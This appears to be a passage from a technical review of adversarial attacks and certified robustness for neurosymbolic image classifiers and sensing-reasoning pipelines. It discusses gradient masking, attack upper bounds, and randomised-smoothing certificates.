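Gürel and colleagues cite the similar trends under white-box and black-box attacks as evidence that the robustness doesn't come only from gradient masking. This is convincing for the main network, because attacks using its own gradients did more damage at every budget than attacks using either substitute's. The network also passes two other checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend: larger budgets did more damage, and accuracy eventually fell to the level of guessing. At a budget of 32, the white-box attack reduced accuracy to 3.63%, below the 8% or so expected from guessing among 12 signs.

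The pipeline's flat steps can't have blocked the attacks either, because none of the attacks tried to compute a gradient through them. When the main network was wrong and the pipeline still gave the right answer, the auxiliary networks had outweighed the main one, rather than the attack's optimisation having failed.

However, gradient masking is a problem because it hides adversarial examples that exist, and these attacks can miss such examples for a different reason. They don't optimise against any of the 18 auxiliary networks, which amounts to treating those networks' derivatives as zero, exactly the effect the yes/no outputs would have had. A defender therefore can't learn from the results how small a change would make both octagon networks fail.

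The agreement between the attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. All three take gradients from networks with the same architecture, trained on the same images with almost the same labels. Carlini and colleagues warn that running many nearly identical attacks adds little. They recommend giving attacks end-to-end access to the full defence, trying BPDA on non-differentiable parts, and running at least one search that uses only labels. If a label-only search broke many images that the gradient attacks had left intact, that would be strong evidence of masking.

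An easier first test would be to attack each auxiliary network using its own gradients, keep the GrabCut mask fixed, and record how often it fails. Most of these networks share the main network's backbone, and Gürel and colleagues don't report training any of them against attacks. There is little reason to expect them to resist such attacks much better than the main network did.

### Attacks with gradients through the rules

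Some systems that combine neural networks and logic are differentiable from end to end, so an attacker can follow the gradient from the final answer back to the input. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested several such systems in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. In each, a neural network reads the input, and a program written in Scallop, a differentiable logic language, computes the answer from the network's outputs. They also trained purely neural versions for comparison and ran white-box attacks on both kinds.

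Richards and colleagues report the share of its original accuracy that each system lost. Converted into accuracy under attack, their results are:

| Task | Neural network only | With logic program |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three handwritten digits | 80% | 91% |
| Counting the 3s and 4s among five digits | 67% | 89–92% |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | 2% | 2–4% |
| Identifying leaves | 35% | 18–26% |
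| Recognising spoken words | 29% | 11–16% |
| Pathfinder (whether a path joins two dots) | 21% | 1–2% |

The ranges cover different settings of the logic program. The budget was about 8 brightness levels for the digits, photographs and Pathfinder images, and about 2 for the leaves.

Logic clearly improved robustness only in the digit tasks, probably because fixed addition replaced neural layers that would have had to learn to add and that an attacker could also have misled. The program didn't check the digits against one another, so one misread digit still gave a wrong sum. For leaves, where the program inferred the species from shape, margin and texture, the system with logic was easier to attack than the one without it.

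In Pathfinder, Richards and colleagues looked at what the network passed to the program. The network had learned to switch a single dot on or off, in the same place for every image, instead of marking the real dots and paths. With this shortcut, the pipeline had ordinary accuracy on clean images but almost none under attack.

None of these systems pairs a main network that answers by itself with auxiliary networks that check it, so the results don't predict how the road-sign recogniser would perform under attack. But they contradict the general idea that adding logical rules makes a system robust to an attacker who can use all its gradients.

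### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that a system classifies correctly after every permitted change. For N images, it is

R(ε) = (1/N) · Σ min[F(x′) = y],

where the minimum runs over all altered versions x′ of an image within the budget. The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single wrong answer makes an image count as 0.

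Nobody can test every version of an image that the attack budget allows. With a budget of 8, each of the 3,072 values in a road-sign image can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions. An attack tries a tiny fraction of them. If it finds one that the pipeline gets wrong, the image is not robust, but if it finds none, it may have missed one. Accuracy under attack is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy.

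Random tests are usually much worse at finding such cases. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

An attacker needs only one image that works, so testers should count an image as broken if any of their attacks breaks it. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks input by input for this reason, and not only by their averages. At a budget of 8, the pipeline failed on about 1,098 of the 3,888 test images under the white-box sensor attack, 796 under the black-box sensor attack and 926 under the black-box pipeline attack. If a single pipeline had produced all three results, its combined accuracy would depend on how far these failures overlap:

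| Overlap between the failures | Images broken by at least one attack | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,098 include all the others | 1,098 | 71.8% |
| The attacks fail or succeed independently | about 2,200 | 43.5% |
| No image fails under two attacks | 2,820 | 27.5% |

The overlap is probably large, because the attacks use similar networks and some images are hard to classify under any disturbance, but the published averages are not enough to confirm this.

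The white-box result comes from a pipeline with different rule weights than the two black-box results. For the pipeline with an adversarial ratio of 0.2, the black-box results alone imply a combined accuracy between 55.7% and 76.2%. Gürel and colleagues could have narrowed this range without a new attack by running the finished white-box images through that pipeline and recording which images failed each time.

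Upper bounds also make it hard to say how much the pipeline gains over its main network. The main network's 43.13% is probably close to its true robust accuracy, because the attack used that network's exact gradients for 1,000 steps. The same attack did not account for most of the pipeline, so the pipeline's 71.76% is probably further above its true robust accuracy. An attack designed for the whole pipeline could therefore considerably reduce the apparent gain of 28.63 points.

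### Certificates as lower bounds

A certificate is a proof that no change within a certain radius can alter a system's answer to a particular input. The share of inputs with an answer that is both correct and certified is the certified accuracy. It can't exceed the true robust accuracy, so the two kinds of measurement enclose it:

certified accuracy ≤ R(ε) ≤ accuracy under attack.

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where possible, but point out that a certificate covers only the inputs someone has checked. They also noted in 2019 that the best uncertified defences often seemed far more robust than anything researchers could prove.

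*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) develops certificates for pipelines that combine neural sensors with weighted rules. The method first bounds how far an attacker can move each sensor's output, then works out what the rules could do with outputs in that range.

For the sensors, they use randomised smoothing. The system adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and averages the sensor's outputs. If the average probability is p, and an attacker changes the input by a total length of at most C (in the ℓ2 norm), the new average must lie between

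Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a sensor with p = 0.95. If C equals σ, the probability can't fall below 0.74, so the sensor's answer is safe. If C is twice σ, the lower limit is 0.36 and the answer might change.

This bound doesn't use gradients, so it would also hold for a sensor that starts with GrabCut and ends with a yes/no output, as long as the average covers the whole chain. The steps that block an end-to-end attack therefore don't rule out a proof. But the proof applies only to the averaged sensor, each answer takes many runs, and GrabCut may work less well on noisy images.

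The second part is easy in the earlier octagon example, where the weights are 1, 1.5 and 2. No single sensor error changes the answer, but any two do. A certificate for any two of the three sensors therefore certifies the pipeline's answer, even if the attacker controls the third. This means the pipeline can have a certificate for an image even when its main network doesn't.

Larger systems of rules are much harder. The final probability is a fraction Z₁/Z₂, where Z₂ adds up the weights of all possible combinations of facts and Z₁ adds up only those in which the answer is "yes". Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness exactly is at least as hard as computing such probabilities, which can take impractically long. They settle for a limit that is easier to compute. If dᵢ is the change in sensor i's output, then for any numbers λᵢ,

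ln(Z₁/Z₂) ≤ max[ln Z₁(d) + Σ λᵢdᵢ] − min[ln Z₂(d′) + Σ λᵢd′ᵢ].

The limit is too pessimistic because the maximum and the minimum may use different changes, d and d′, although a real attack makes only one set of changes. The λ terms cancel if d and d′ are equal, and a good choice of λ reduces the pessimism when they aren't. The method tries many values of λ and keeps the lowest limit. It still has to compute Z₁ and Z₂, so it works only for rules that allow this in reasonable time.

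### Certified results for primates and share prices

Yang and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 18 kinds of primate. They trained 25 sensors, one for each kind and one for each of seven larger groups, such as apes and monkeys. The rules state, for example, that every gorilla is a great ape and that nothing is both a monkey and a lemur. These are some of the certified accuracies:

| Radius C | Without rules | With rules, 10% of sensors attacked | With rules, 50% of sensors attacked |
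|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 57% | 88% | 62% |
| 0.50 | 46–48% | 83% | 56% |
| 1.00 | 16–17% | 73% | 26% |

The noise level σ was 0.12 in the first row and 0.50 in the others.

The rules make a large difference when the attacker reaches only two or three sensors, but most of the benefit disappears when half are under attack. At a radius of 1.00, the gain falls from 56 points to 10. Yang and colleagues suggest that once many sensors are wrong, the rules can favour the wrong answer.

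The percentages also depend on the assumption that the attacker disturbs a randomly chosen share of the sensors while the rest see the original photograph. In an ordinary pipeline, all the sensors read the same altered photograph, so the percentages are not lower bounds for an attacker who changes the photograph itself.

The certified radii are also small. A certificate would need a radius of 1.74, with pixel values from 0 to 1, to cover every change that a budget of 8 allows on a 32-by-32 colour image. A larger image would need a larger radius.

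A certified answer can also be wrong. With a radius of 0.25, σ = 0.25 and 20% of sensors under attack, the pipeline's answer was provably stable in 89.5% of cases but both stable and correct in 76.1%, and only the lower figure counts towards robust accuracy.

In a second experiment, on extracting share prices from news articles, the attacker targeted every sensor. The rules required the two days' prices, the percentage change and its direction to agree. When the attacker could lower the sensors' confidence in their top choices by 0.5, certified accuracy was 100% with the rules and 94.7% without them. With a reduction of 0.9, the figures were 58.8% and 38.4%.

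However, the attacker in this experiment changed the confidences directly, not the words of an article. The results certify the rules but not the complete pipeline, because they don't limit how far a change in wording could move the confidences. The accuracy figures also seem to be based on different measures. For the version without rules, Yang and colleagues report 91.3% accuracy before any attack but 99.7% certified accuracy under a small attack, which would be impossible if both figures used the same measure.

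### When rules add robustness and when they only inherit it

The theorem by Gürel and colleagues gives conditions under which the pipeline beats its main network. It takes each sensor's error rate under attack as given, so it doesn't certify any particular image. Besides independent errors, it has another demanding condition. In the two-class version with one permissive and one preventative model, like the single pair of rules for each road sign, the theorem can apply only if the main network's average accuracy on the mixture of clean and attacked images is below about 25%, even if both auxiliary models are perfect. Since the main network is right on 99% of clean images, the theorem can't apply if at least a quarter of the images are clean. The measured gains don't depend on the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee them.

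*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) studies a design in which a recogniser estimates attributes of an image, such as colour and shape. A probabilistic circuit, a model that can calculate exact probabilities efficiently, then turns these attributes into a class. The design has no main network, and the image can affect the answer only through the attributes.

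A theorem limits how far an attack can move the pipeline's class probabilities in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If an attack can move the distribution of each attribute k by at most tₖ, it can move the distribution over classes by at most t₁ + t₂ + … + t_K. The proof assumes that the attributes are independent of one another once the image is known. The theorem concerns an average over images, but the same reasoning works for each image. For example, if an attack can move each of four attributes by at most 0.05, the class probabilities can shift by at most 0.20. If "stop" has probability 0.70 and the next most likely sign has 0.20, the attack can at worst change these to 0.50 and 0.40, so the answer is still "stop".

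Chen and Zhao conclude that the system's robustness depends only on the recogniser. This is more accurate as a description of the limit they prove on an attack's effect. The circuit can't make the effect exceed that limit, but the way a system combines attributes can keep it well below.

Chen and Zhao's improved version, RNPC, tolerates some wrong attributes. In their example, a no-entry sign is red and round and has a slash. If an attack changes the estimated colour to blue, the description no longer fits any sign in the set, but it is still closest to "no entry", so RNPC counts it as evidence for that sign. This works if the classes differ in enough attributes. If any two signs differ in at least three, RNPC can tolerate one wrong attribute. Chen and Zhao call the number of wrong attributes it can tolerate a radius, but this radius is measured in attributes, not pixel changes.

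On images of five digits, chosen so that RNPC could absorb two errors, RNPC stayed above 80% accuracy while the original version fell below 40% under changes of about 28 brightness levels aimed at one digit at a time. These accuracies are also upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them. As in the white-box sensor attack, the attacker optimised against part of the system rather than its final answer.

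More error tolerance isn't always better. When Chen and Zhao let RNPC tolerate errors in all five digits, every description matched every class, so neither the image nor any attack could affect the answer. Accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack.

RNPC's advantage largely disappeared on road signs from the German benchmark that Gürel and colleagues also used. Each attribute had its own small network, but an attack on one attribute also made the others much less accurate, often causing more errors than RNPC could tolerate. Chen and Zhao suspect that the networks had learned to rely on features that occur together. For example, every diamond-shaped sign in the set is white, so a network may use the shape to predict the colour. Training the networks on adversarial examples aimed at randomly chosen attributes reduced these side effects and made both versions more robust.
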